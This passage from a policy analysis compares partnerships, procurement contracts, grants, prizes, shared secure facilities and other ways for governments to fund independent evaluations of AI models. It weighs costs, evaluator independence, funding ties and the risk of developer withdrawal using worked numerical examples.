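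Even so, automation could make many partnerships unnecessary. If building the test in the example cost 50 instead of 600, a contract worth 900 would cost 500. Before setting up a partnership to build an expensive test, a buyer should therefore ask whether a cheap automated one would inform the same decision.

### How much does reduced independence cost?

A buyer can estimate *d* by multiplying the chance that the evaluator softens or omits a finding by the share of the value lost if it does. A 1-in-10 chance of losing half the value gives the 5% in the example. A 1-in-3 chance of the same loss gives about 17%, and the partnership is then no longer worthwhile.

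The Gujarat pollution study suggests that 5% could be optimistic, since auditors paid by the factories missed most violations of the particulate limit. An AI evaluator in a partnership usually isn't working for the developer's money, so its bias should be smaller, but no comparable measurement exists for AI.

Evaluators may also have ties to developers before a partnership begins. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum are closely tied to industry and to charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work. His examples include Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight and previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, and Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who was a founding adviser at Transluce.

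These examples are evidence that the organisations are connected, not that any findings were altered. *d* measures only the independence lost through the partnership, so if the evaluator would have the same ties under a contract, the buyer should lower its estimate of *B* for both arrangements. A buyer that hires one Forum member to check another should also ask about shared directors and donors.

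### Why would the developer join?

The example so far leaves out the developer's costs. If providing access costs the developer 80, the total gain falls from 105 to 25. The developer will join only if it expects to gain at least 80 itself.

The developer might gain that much from the evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) mentions benefits to a company such as confirmation of its own evaluations and access to expertise that complements its internal work. The government could also pay the developer the 80. This payment would use up most of the public's gain, so the partnership would fail if *d* exceeded about 8%.

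For a large developer, however, staff time and computing are minor costs. A company with revenue of €20 billion a year earns €80,000 in about two minutes. Delay is a bigger concern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that postponing a release for extra testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. If a one-day delay cost the company just 1% of that day's revenue, it would lose about €550,000, more than five times the public's gain from the partnership. Testing earlier versions of a model during training can keep the evaluation from delaying the release, so it is likely to persuade a developer more than a government payment would.

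A developer's interest in a partnership also depends on what it expects the evaluators to find. If it agrees only to tests it is confident of passing, the partnership will run smoothly, but the results will rarely change a decision, so the public will benefit less than the buyer assumed.

### If the developer withdraws

The partners face the greatest risk after they have built the test but before the evaluator has received the model. In the example, they have by then spent 600 on the test and, we assume, all 150 on coordination. If the developer withdraws, they lose 550 even if they still receive the 200 of other revenue. The partnership is worthwhile only if the chance of withdrawal is below about 16%.

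A developer can also stay in the partnership and demand terms that are worse for the other partners. Once those partners have built the test, they need to spend only another 200 on access and verification to get results worth up to 900. Continuing would make financial sense for them until *d* reached about 78%, although they would not have started if *d* had been above 17%. If the contract is incomplete, the developer can use every unsettled detail to ask for another concession.

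Developers have already given less than people expected. Mowshowitz suspects that OpenAI's November agreements are a retreat from Altman's pledge. When the first American access agreements were new, Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, was unsure that voluntary commitments would be effective and pointed to a comparable British arrangement from 2023. Her doubts were only partly justified, because the American agreements did lead to evaluations. But none of this is evidence that the chance of withdrawal is below 16%.

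The partners can reduce the danger by settling access before they pay for the test. They can also build a test that works on any model, so that they can still use it on a rival's model or on the released version. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend building such tests where possible. Finally, the developer can deposit 550 with a neutral party, which would pay the other partners if the developer withdrew without good reason. A deposit that small wouldn't deter a large company from withdrawing, but it would compensate the other partners.

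### Other evaluators, and the donors who support them

A partnership can harm evaluators outside it. If a government tests models for free, developers have less reason to pay anyone else. A partnership also occupies scarce specialists. The six METR employees at Anthropic, more than a tenth of METR's staff, can't do other work at the same time. If joining the partnership in the example led a team to abandon an independent evaluation with a net public value above 105, the public would be worse off.

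This loss isn't inevitable. Thurnherr and colleagues list failure to develop the wider field as a drawback when governments work alone, but not when they work with contractors, who may gain experience they can use elsewhere. Before forming a partnership, a buyer should ask the specialists what they would otherwise work on, and require the partners to publish methods that other evaluators can reuse.

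Many partnerships also rely on donations to the evaluator. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 38% of the organization's 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI and Anthropic employees. The donations were unrestricted, and Transluce bars staff with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. Even so, if the two companies' share prices fell, Transluce could lose income just when the public most wanted to know what had gone wrong at those companies.

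Suppose that all 200 of the other revenue in the example came from donations. If the donations stopped, the partnership would lose 95 because its net cost would rise to 950. Even while they continue, society is still using those 200 of resources, so the partnership looks worthwhile to the public buyer only because donors pay part of the bill. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient and, like Kalkar and colleagues, proposes a common fund.

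Developers can't easily replace the donors one by one without damaging independence. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent, for example by holding no shares in the company and receiving no funding from it. But Anthropic pays Faculty, so it evidently doesn't apply the funding rule to every evaluator.

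### What the existing cases can show

No published study appears to compare the cost or quality of AI evaluations under procurement contracts with those under partnerships. Prices are public for the European and British tenders, but few results are, while the American and British partnerships have produced results without making their full costs public. The work also differs, because governments have mostly used contracts to get tests built and partnerships to run tests on unreleased models.

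These cases show that both partnerships and tenders can work. Partnerships have obtained unreleased models with reduced safeguards, and a tender can leave the government owning a test. But the cases are not enough to tell whether the same evaluation would have been cheaper or better under the other arrangement.

Scale AI argued that its arrangement with the US institute would spare governments the expense of their own testing system, but it published no figures. Gekker and colleagues recommend joint public and private investment in security measures that no single company can justify commercially, but they base this on expert judgement rather than measured savings.

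A government with ten similar tests to commission could get better evidence by randomly assigning five to joint teams and five to contractors. It would record everyone's hours, including the developer's, and have the same outsiders check all ten. Ten tests are too few to detect a small difference in quality, but they should be enough to show whether a partnership cuts access costs by roughly the three-quarters assumed in the example.

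### Cheaper remedies

A government may be able to remove the obstacle to a purchase without a partnership. The table shows several alternatives applied to the same example, with the public value at 900 unless stated otherwise.

| Remedy | What changes | Gain or loss, thousands of euros |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership | Cheaper access and verification, but coordination costs and less independence | +105 |
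| The government negotiates access, then buys the evaluation | Access falls to 100 | +150, before the cost of negotiating |
| Two governments share one purchase | Each pays half the evaluator's shortfall and does its own verification | +250 each |
| Shared secure facility | Access falls to 100, plus a fee of 100 | +50 |
| Grant to test a released model | Access costs nothing | +250 |
| Prize with three equal competitors, testing a released model | The prize must be at least 1,600 | −950 at best |

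Negotiating access on the evaluator's behalf may be the best of these remedies for an unreleased model. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public institutes do this for risks whose costs fall mainly on outsiders. It saves as much on access as a partnership would, but the evaluator stays outside the partnership. In the example, it is better than a partnership if the negotiations cost less than 45. But the developer can still refuse, and a government that wants to stay on good terms with the company may not press hard for access.

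A grant doesn't make an evaluation cheaper than a contract would. In the example, a funder would have to give the evaluator 800 to do the evaluation, and checking the results would still cost 250, so the total would be the same.

Grants don't solve the problem of access either. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, noted in a call for research on evaluations that outside evaluators already face significant limits on access. A developer that offers grants can also provide access, but it may keep the benefits to itself. When Anthropic offered to fund outside tests in 2024, The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools* said it was unclear how the company would share the results with the rest of the industry. A grant can work well for released models, because ordinary access to them costs very little. But the result is less useful if the government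 needed it before the release.

Prizes suit small, quick contributions whose quality the buyer can check on public models, such as a better automatic grader. They are poorly suited to expensive tests because the losing teams must also cover their own costs. If three equally good teams each spend 600, and only the winner receives the prize and 200 in other revenue, the prize must be at least 1,600 for them to break even on average. Small nonprofits would also have to find the 600 before they knew whether they had won.

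Under an advance purchase commitment, a buyer promises to pay for results if someone builds a test that meets agreed conditions. This works best when several governments commit together. In the example, the evaluator needs 800 beyond its other revenue, so two governments could each promise 400. If each values the results at 900 and spends 250 on verification, each gains 250. The promises have to be binding because either government would gain more if the other paid for everything and published the report.

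The conditions should let the governments refuse a test that is out of date when delivered. A weaker option is to publish guidance on which evaluations the law may later require. Thurnherr and colleagues think this could encourage private investment, but warn that overconfident guidance would discourage evaluators from trying anything else.

Shared secure facilities reduce the cost of access for many evaluations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports solid academic agreement that secure infrastructure can allow deeper outside scrutiny with limited security trade-offs. It also acknowledges that existing facilities fall short of what is possible. Suppose a facility costs €2 million a year. With 20 evaluations a year, it would have to charge €100,000 for each, and it would need at least 14 a year for the evaluation in the example to be worthwhile.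 Five developers that each release a model every two months would provide enough work, but only if most of them agreed to use the same facility.

Governments can also take on some of an evaluator's legal liability. Thurnherr and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability can pressure outside evaluators into exploitative contracts. They think liability cover and fast grants are useful for perhaps two to four years but may not be sustainable for longer.

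A government can stop such subsidies once the market condition is met. If negotiated access costs 100, the evaluator in the example needs 700 of other revenue to cover its costs without public money. Four customers paying 175 each would be enough, although the government would still have to pay for its own checks.
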